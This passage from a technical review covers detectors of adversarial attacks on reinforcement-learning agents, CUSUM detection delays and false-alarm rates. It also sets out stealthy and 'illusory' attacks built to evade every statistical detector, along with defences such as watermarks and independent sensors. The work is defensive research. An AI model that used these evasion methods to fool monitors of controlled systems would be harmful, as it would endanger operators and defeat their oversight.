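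The tests used four simulated team tasks. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. In Tag and World Comm, a team chases an opponent. In Pistonball, ten pistons move a ball, and their observations are camera-like images. Each cell shows the AUC, followed by the team's average reward.

| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – / −12.7 | – / 101.8 | – / 37.6 | – / 228.6 |
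| Trained to minimise the reward | 0.996 / −107.6 | 0.993 / 64.9 | 0.995 / 26.7 | 0.999 / 83.1 |
| Random actions | 0.995 / −75.6 | 0.843 / 68.1 | 0.677 / 30.4 | 0.997 / 202.1 |
| Small shift that lowers estimated value | 0.674 / −42.7 | 0.653 / 90.4 | 0.884 / 34.7 | 0.581 / 215.1 |
| Aware of the detector, less cautious | 0.929 / −96.9 | 0.988 / 65.1 | 0.992 / 27.8 | 0.907 / 95.5 |
| Aware of the detector, more cautious | 0.954 / −89.6 | 0.968 / 69.2 | 0.912 / 30.1 | 0.876 / 139.3 |

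The AUC here is for whole episodes, so it isn't comparable with accuracies for single decisions. The detector almost always caught the most damaging attack, and within five steps on average at a very low false positive rate. The table doesn't quite support Kazari and colleagues' conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. In Tag, random actions did 91% as much damage as the worst attack and were detected with an AUC of 0.843. In World Comm, they did 66% as much, with an AUC of 0.677.

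The discrete version of the detector requires dividing each action component into intervals. With three intervals per component, World Comm's nine components give $3^9=19{,}683$ possible actions, while the Gaussian detector needs only 54 outputs. The Gaussian detector had a higher AUC than the discrete version in 16 of 20 comparisons. The four exceptions were all random actions or small shifts in Tag and World Comm.

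Ignoring the covariance between components, by treating them as independent, reduced the detector's AUC for random actions from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 1 had an even larger effect in Multiwalker, where this AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.55. A designer who doesn't know which attack to expect has no obvious way to choose $w$.

Kazari and colleagues argue that the Gaussian model is reasonable because the average score in normal episodes is close to $-d/2$. In Multiwalker, for example, it is −2.010, and $-d/2$ is −2. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that fits the scale of its covariance by maximum likelihood produces an average of $-d/2$ on its training distribution whether or not the actions are Gaussian. The variance of the score would be a better check.

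The difference matters when there are two good actions. Suppose a drone passes a pole with a yaw rate of either −0.5 or 0.5, equally often, and the observer can't predict which. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Both normal actions then score −0.5, which is the expected mean score, while flying straight at the pole scores 0, the most normal score possible. The second CUSUM would detect this if the drone kept flying straight, but perhaps not before the collision. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that a single Gaussian can be a poor fit in such cases.

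### What replaces the class probability

If the policy outputs a continuous command, each method needs a measure other than the probability of the chosen action. The methods also differ in how much information they use beyond the current observation.

| Detector | Counterpart for a continuous command | Evidence besides the current observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INRD | Curvature of the critic's value estimate | None |
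| Activation profile | Distance between activations, unchanged | None |
| AD³ | Density of the next command given the last | Earlier commands |
| Transition density | Density, with the command as a coordinate | Previous state, command and reward |
| MLAH | Error in the expected return, unchanged | Rewards |
| Gaussian score with CUSUM | Density of the command | Another agent's observations |

INRD is the hardest to convert. Suppose the policy adds Gaussian noise of fixed size $\sigma$ to a mean action $\mu(x)$. The preferred action at $x_0$ is $\mu(x_0)$, and its cost at a nearby observation is

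$$J(x)=\frac{\lVert\mu(x)-\mu(x_0)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

This is lowest at $x_0$, so the gradient there is zero and INRD's step is zero divided by zero. The curvature at $x_0$ also can't be negative, although negative curvature was supposed to mark a normal observation. Using the curvature of the command instead would fail for the linear cart controller, because that curvature is zero with or without an attack.

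The critic's estimate $\hat V(x)$ is a more promising substitute. In their continuous-control experiments, Tekgul and Marchal attack the policy by searching for nearby observations with a low $\hat V$. At a local minimum of $\hat V(x)+\tfrac c2\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2$, the earlier argument applies with $\hat V$ in place of $J$. The argument gives no reason to expect a trace from an attack that ignores the critic and changes the action as much as possible. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested only discrete actions, so whether this version works is unknown.

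AD³ could replace its table of action pairs with a Gaussian for the next command given the last one. Small biases would then be hard to detect, because the KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal width is $b^2/2$, where $b$ is the distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. The steady yaw bias of 0.02 that drove the drone into a wall in an earlier example would produce a divergence of only 0.005 if the next command had a standard deviation of 0.2.

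The Gaussian score has the same weakness because it squares the error, which discards the sign that distinguishes a steady bias from noise. A constant bias of $b$ standard deviations lowers the score's mean by $b^2/2$, which adds $b^2/\sqrt{2d}$ per step to the CUSUM before $w$ is subtracted. With one component and the $w=0.05$ that Kazari and colleagues used for Pistonball, a bias below about 0.27 standard deviations never accumulates.

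More fundamentally, this detector relies on a teammate whose own sensors can show that an action doesn't suit the true situation. If a lone drone predicted its own action from the false image, the prediction would be right, because the policy responds to that image as it normally does. The predictor would need a second sensor or earlier observations, and it would then resemble the detectors in the previous section. The 2025 experiments manipulated actions directly, so the evidence that teammates can detect perturbed observations comes from the earlier study, which used discrete actions.

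### Comparison with SHAP

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, Tekgul and Marchal, Pintor and colleagues, and Kazari and colleagues all compare detectors with one another or with earlier methods, but none includes a detector that uses SHAP values computed on the same policy. The reported numbers can't replace that comparison, because INRD's detection rates are for single Atari frames at 1% false positives, AD³'s are for whole games, and the lander's SHAP detector is scored by its accuracy over all images in a landing.

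Algebra can replace the experiment for nearest-neighbour detectors that rescale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1 before measuring distances, as Pintor and colleagues do with activations. A SHAP value in the last hidden layer is the neuron's activation minus a constant, multiplied by a weight. Rescaling removes the constant and the size of the weight, which leaves the rescaled activation, with its sign reversed if the weight is negative. With five outputs and no zero weights, the signature therefore contains five copies of each rescaled activation, apart from sign. All distances grow by a factor of $\sqrt5$, so the detector ranks every observation the same way whether it uses SHAP values or activations.

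The same is true of a policy with continuous commands, provided its output layer is linear. SHAP values could still make a difference in earlier layers or at the input, where the path to the command is non-linear, or in a detector that learns from attacked examples. Those are the cases where it would be informative to compare INRD, an activation profile and a SHAP detector on one policy, with the same attacks and false positive rate.

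## From single scores to alarms, and attacks that leave no statistical trace

Per-step accuracy is a poor guide to how a detector would perform in operation. The recurrent SHAP detector for the drone classified 91% of inputs correctly in validation. If it makes errors equally often on normal and attacked steps, it would wrongly flag 9% of normal steps. At 20 steps per second, that is about 1.8 false alarms every second in normal flight.

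Most of its alarms would also be false. If an attacker perturbs one step in 1,000, then over a million steps the detector would flag 910 of the 1,000 attacked steps and 89,910 of the 999,000 normal ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 9% to about 0.09%, which would still mean a false alarm every 55 seconds. This problem doesn't show up on a balanced test set, where 91% of the alarms would be real.

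Attacks often last for many steps, so an operator may prefer to count flights rather than steps. Suppose flights last ten minutes, an attacker targets one flight in 1,000, and the detector catches every attack and averages one false alarm per hour. About 15% of normal flights would have a false alarm, and fewer than 1% of the flights with an alarm would be under attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the consequences of a false alarm are.

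### Voting over several steps

An obvious remedy is to raise the alarm only if at least six of ten successive steps look abnormal. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 9% per step would become 0.008% per window. With two separate windows per second, there would be one false alarm every 104 minutes on average.

But successive images are nearly the same, so the detector's errors on them tend to occur together. Suppose low sun shines into the camera on 5% of steps, and the detector flags 90% of those steps and 4.7% of the rest. The overall rate is still 9%. But nearly every window in low sun triggers an alarm, so the alarm rate per window is about 5%, over 600 times the rate for independent errors.

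A simple formula shows how much correlation costs. If the scores on any two of $n$ steps have correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent scores. With $\rho=0.5$, ten steps are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of steps is worth more than two. In practice the correlation fades over time, so longer windows do help, but slowly.

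An attacker can also make missed detections occur together. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues add one precomputed pattern to every frame, so a detector that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The attack by He and colleagues could have a similar effect because each perturbation depends on earlier ones.

### CUSUM and detection delay

Voting also discards information, because a score just above the threshold counts as much as an extreme one. The CUSUM test, which appeared earlier in a detector for teams of agents, adds up the scores themselves. In its standard form, each step contributes the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

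$$c_t=\max\Big\{0,\ c_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_1(r_t)}{p_0(r_t)}\Big\}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the residual, $p_0$ is its distribution during normal operation and $p_1$ is its distribution under attack. The detector raises an alarm when $c_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long normal period doesn't build up a negative total that would delay the alarm once an attack begins.

Suppose the residuals are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and an attack shifts their mean from 0 to $\mu$. Each step contributes $\mu r_t-\mu^2/2$ to the sum. With $\mu=0.5$, a residual of 1.2 adds 0.475, and a residual of −0.4 subtracts 0.325. The average contribution is $-\mu^2/2$ on normal steps and $+\mu^2/2$ on attacked ones. The average on attacked steps is the information per step, $I$, which equals the KL divergence between the two distributions.

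A threshold of $h=\ln T$ keeps the average time between false alarms at $T$ steps or more. The sum rises by $I$ per step under attack, so

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln T}{I}.$$

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, rely on a classical theorem that no detector can have a shorter worst-case delay than this when false alarms are rare, and that CUSUM reaches the limit. At 20 steps per second, the formula gives these delays:

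| Shift in standard deviations | Information per step | One false alarm per minute | One per hour | One per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 s | 1.1 s | 1.4 s |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 2.8 s | 4.5 s | 5.7 s |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 71 s | 112 s | 144 s |

With one false alarm per hour, CUSUM takes about 89 steps to detect a shift of 0.5 and about 2,240 steps to detect a shift of 0.1. Small attacks take much longer to detect because halving the shift quadruples the delay. Reducing false alarms from one per hour to one per day increases the delay by only 28%.

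These figures assume the designer knows the shift in advance. If a CUSUM is tuned to a shift of 0.5 but the true shift is 0.1, each step lowers the sum by 0.075 on average, so it doesn't build up. A generalised likelihood ratio test avoids this by searching over possible attacks at every step, which takes more computation. The formula is also too optimistic when residuals are correlated, for the same reason as in voting.

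The delay matters only relative to the time an attack needs to do harm. In the earlier example of a drone flying beside a wall one metre away, a steady bias of 0.02 radians per second in the yaw command caused a collision after about seven seconds. If the bias shifts the residual by 0.5 standard deviations, the alarm comes after 4.5 seconds, when the drone has drifted 0.4 metres towards the wall. If the shift is 0.1 standard deviations, the alarm comes more than a minute and a half after the crash. The shift has to be at least 0.4 standard deviations for the alarm to come before the collision.

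Short attacks, by contrast, give a detector few steps in which to raise an alarm. Hickling and colleagues perturbed only five consecutive steps of each drone flight. By the same rough formula, a detector that raises one false alarm per hour would need a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations to detect such an attack by the fifth step.

### Stealthy attacks on the command

An attacker who wants to delay the alarm should keep $I$ small. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) note in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* that most earlier work, including a 2010 paper by Mo and Sinopoli, measured stealth against one particular test. They instead ask how much harm an attacker can do without any test detecting the attack.

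In their model, the attacker replaces the commands sent to a linear system with Gaussian noise but does not tamper with the sensor readings. The attacker knows the system's equations, its noise levels and the controller's intended commands, but not the actual noise values. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate. It is $\epsilon$-stealthy if no detector can keep catching most attacks while its false positive rate falls faster than $e^{-\epsilon k}$, where $k$ is the number of readings so far. Bai and colleagues show that this essentially limits the KL divergence per step to $\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ takes the place of $I$ in the delay formula.

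They measure harm by the squared error of the controller's predictions, scaled by the normal variance of the residual. If this error is $P_W$ without an attack and $\tilde P_W$ with one, then

$$\tilde P_W\le P_W+N_y\Big(\bar\delta\big(\tfrac{\epsilon}{N_y}\big)-1\Big),\qquad \bar\delta(x)=2x+1+\ln\bar\delta(x),$$

where $N_y$ is the number of sensor readings per step. With one reading and $\epsilon=0.005$, the attack can add up to 0.15 to the error. A steady shift of 0.1 standard deviations is equally hard to detect but adds only 0.01.

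In systems with enough separate commands, an attacker can reach the bound by adding filtered random noise to the command. The residuals stay independent and centred on zero, but their variance rises by 15%. A CUSUM that looks for a shift in the mean would be the wrong test, and even a suitable test would need about 112 seconds to detect the attack at one false alarm per hour. The attacker gains nothing by also observing the system's state, because knowing the intended command is enough for the optimal attack.

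When $\epsilon=0$, the bound allows no increase in error, so a strictly stealthy attacker can do no harm by this measure. The result assumes that the sensors are genuine and that every motion of the system changes their readings. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) uses the power spectra of linear systems to derive explicit formulas for similar trade-offs and for the worst attacks.

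Russo and Proutiere study the same trade-off in general Markov decision processes. Their attacker sees the true state, knows the reward function and changes the action after the policy has chosen it. The attacker either knows the transition probabilities or learns an attack by reinforcement learning. They define an attack as $\epsilon$-stealthy if

$$I=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\phi}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]\le\epsilon,$$

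where $P$ gives the normal probabilities of the next state and $P^{\phi}$ gives them under the attack $\phi$. An attack can hide only in the system's own randomness. If every action has a certain outcome, a wrong outcome exposes the attacker immediately.

This definition replaces the usual limit on the size of the change. In a simulated inventory problem, where a manager orders stock under uncertain demand, an attack with limited changes and one with limited information did similar damage, but the second took about three times as long to detect. The best stealthy attack was random, as it was for Bai and colleagues. A defender can use the same mathematics to calculate the least detectable attack that causes a given loss under each policy, and so compare policies before deploying one.

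### Illusory attacks on the observations

An attacker who controls the observations can do better. Suppose the cart from the earlier examples is at rest at position 0.3, and the attacker reports −0.3, so the policy pushes the cart away from the centre. The attacker then simulates a cart that starts at −0.3 and receives the same pushes, and reports the simulated cart's position and velocity. Without noise, the two carts stay 0.6 apart, so when the simulated cart settles at the centre, the real one comes to rest at 0.6. Every reading is consistent with the previous reading and the command. If carts normally start at 0.3 and −0.3 equally often, the reported starting positions are normal too.

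Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, call this a perfect illusory attack. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of everything the agent observes and does in an episode, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution under an attack $\nu$. An $\epsilon$-illusory attack minimises the agent's return subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)\le\epsilon,$$

and a perfect one changes the observations but has a divergence of zero. Here $\epsilon$ applies to the whole episode, not to one step.

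A one-step example shows how leaving no statistical trace limits the damage an attacker can do. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and state B with probability 2/3, and the agent earns an average of 1 by responding correctly. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the agent then observes A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. An attacker who always lies in state A and lies half the time in state B leaves the observed frequencies unchanged, but reduces the agent's average return only to 1/6.

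Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the attacks on four simulated control tasks. The agents used PEDM, the ensemble of dynamics models from Mittag and colleagues' comparison, with a CUSUM rule tuned to flag about 3% of normal episodes. The table's ordinary attack is learned and ignores detection. Each cell gives the average return, then the share of episodes the detector flagged.

| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | $\epsilon$-illusory | Perfect illusory |
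| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −189 / 3.2% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 3.6% | −1,205 / 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500 / 3.2% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 3.7% | 30 / 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3.1% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 / 2.8% | −762 / 95.6% | −261 / 1.6% | 679 / 3.1% |

The detector flagged illusory attacks about as often as normal episodes, or less often. The harm they did varied more, and on Hopper the perfect attack reduced the return by only 29%, even with five times the perturbation budget of the other two attacks.

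The detector flagged 0% of the attacked HalfCheetah episodes, but it would have flagged about 3% if they had been indistinguishable from normal ones. They must have had unusually low anomaly scores, so a test that also flags scores that are too low might catch them. The low scores may result from the attack's training method, which replaces the full divergence with a penalty on the squared distance between each false observation and the one predicted from the previous observation and action. Franzmeyer and colleagues also adjusted the limit to the detector's sensitivity on each task, so another detector might do better against the same attack.

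They also showed videos of Pendulum and CartPole to ten graduate-level students who didn't know the purpose of the study. The students judged whether each video showed the same system they had seen unattacked in the introduction. They answered no for 34% of normal videos, 32% of $\epsilon$-illusory ones and 81% of those with ordinary attacks. This is weak evidence that people can't detect illusory attacks, because the group was small and suspected about a third of the normal videos.

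These attacks require far more access than putting a sticker on a lens does. The attacker must know the true starting state, control every reading, see the agent's actions and have an accurate simulator. The learned version must also be trained against the agent's policy. Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the agent has no separate reward signal during operation that could contradict the false readings.

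Two papers apply related ideas to other agents. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents built on visual world models, includes an illusory-style attack as a baseline. This baseline penalises the distance between the perturbed frame and the one predicted by a learned dynamics model, which is the same distance a residual detector would measure. The penalty keeps single frames plausible but doesn't guarantee that whole episodes have a normal distribution. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) concerns agents that are still learning. The attacker makes the transitions appear to follow a randomly chosen false model, and the agent loses much more reward than it does under a fixed false model.

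### An attacker who has to learn the system

A perfect simulator is a strong assumption. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, drop it. Their attacker first eavesdrops to learn the transition probabilities, then takes over the system and sends the agent false states from the learned model. The agent has no model of the system, only an estimate $\hat Q$ of the return from each state and action. For each state-action pair $(s,a)$, the detector averages

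$$d=\hat Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\hat V(s')$$

over all visits, where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. This is essentially the one-step error that MLAH monitors, with the sign reversed. If $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the error in $\hat Q$, the detector raises an alarm when any average exceeds $(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$ in size.

Let $\Phi_{\min}$ be the smallest change in expected value, over all state-action pairs, that results from the errors in the attacker's model. With enough data, the detector catches the attack without false alarms if

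$$\nu\,\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon,$$

where $\nu$ is the fraction of time the attack is active. With $\gamma=0.4$, $\bar\epsilon=0.1$ and a constant attack, $\Phi_{\min}$ has to exceed 0.28. If the attack is active half the time, it has to exceed 0.56. The condition may be stricter than necessary, since it demands a noticeable change for every pair, while one large average is enough to trigger the alarm.

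The agent therefore has to know the system better than the attacker does. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the agent's learning time must grow in proportion to the attacker's learning time multiplied by $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$. That factor is about 9 for $\gamma=0.4$, the value in their simulation, and about 4 million for $\gamma=0.99$, which is more typical of control tasks. Their simulation, a random walk with 11 states and three actions, confirmed the proportional growth. They leave systems with continuous states, such as drones, to future work.

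### Attribution detectors face the same limit

These limits also apply to a SHAP detector, because its signatures are a function of the same observations. As in the earlier information argument, processing the data can't increase the KL divergence. A perfect illusory attack therefore produces signatures with exactly their normal distribution, including any sequence of ten signatures that a recurrent detector might use. Keeping the background set secret wouldn't help, since the distributions match for every background set.

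For an $\epsilon$-illusory attack, the divergence limits the detection rate of every detector that relies on the observations and actions. If $\alpha$ is the false positive rate per episode and $q$ is the true positive rate, then

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{q}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}\le\epsilon .$$

With $\alpha=3\%$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, no such detector can catch more than about 17% of attacked episodes, whether it uses residuals, activations or SHAP values. With $\epsilon=1$ the limit is about 69%.

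These limits apply to attacks that meet the definition. The learned attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues only approximate it. These attacks were trained to keep observations predictable, but not to keep the policy's attributions normal, so a SHAP detector could catch one that a dynamics model misses, especially with camera images. Franzmeyer and colleagues did not test such a detector, and an attacker could also train attacks to keep the attributions normal.

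### Watermarks, independent sensors and trusted channels

To detect a perfect illusory attack, the defender needs information that the attacker doesn't have or can't change. One option is a watermark, a small random signal that the controller secretly adds to its commands. Because the real system responds to this signal and an old recording doesn't contain that response, the controller can detect replayed readings by comparing them with the response it expects. Rani and Franceschetti describe watermarking as a countermeasure to replay attacks, and private randomness as a countermeasure to attackers who know the system perfectly.

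The delay formula also applies to watermarks, where a stronger watermark triggers the alarm sooner but disturbs the flight more. If the watermark's effect on the readings has a standard deviation half that of the normal residual, readings that lack this effect provide 0.125 units of information per step on average, and the alarm takes about 4.5 seconds at one false alarm per hour. With a watermark that has a fifth of that effect, the alarm takes 112 seconds.

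A watermark fails if the attacker can read the final command, because the attacker's simulator can then include the response to the watermark. It also doesn't detect attacks that add something to genuine readings. A cart whose reported position is always 0.3 too high still responds correctly to every push, and so does the scene in a slightly perturbed camera image. Watermarks are therefore poorly suited to detecting the attacks in the SHAP experiments, which perturb real images.

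A second, independent sensor makes a constant offset detectable. Suppose the cart has two position sensors, each with an error of standard deviation 0.05, and the attacker can change only one of them. An offset of 0.3 shifts the difference between their readings by 4.2 standard deviations, so CUSUM detects it in one or two steps. At one false alarm per hour, CUSUM detects even an offset of 0.02 in about 14 seconds. In the earlier residual test, the filter's estimate gradually moved to the false position, but here the two sensors' readings continue to differ. Detection depends on the offset's size rather than how quickly it grows, so introducing it slowly doesn't help the attacker avoid detection. The protection disappears if both sensors use the same compromised network, and ordinary calibration errors limit how small an offset the test can detect.

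Cryptographic authentication can also stop an attacker from altering readings between the sensor and the policy, but not from deceiving the sensor itself, for example with a false GPS signal or a pattern in front of the camera. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences alone may not be enough and call for better protection of observation channels. The theorem by Bai and colleagues gives a reason for protecting these channels first, because in their linear model with genuine readings, an attacker who alters only the commands can't do harm without leaving a statistical trace.
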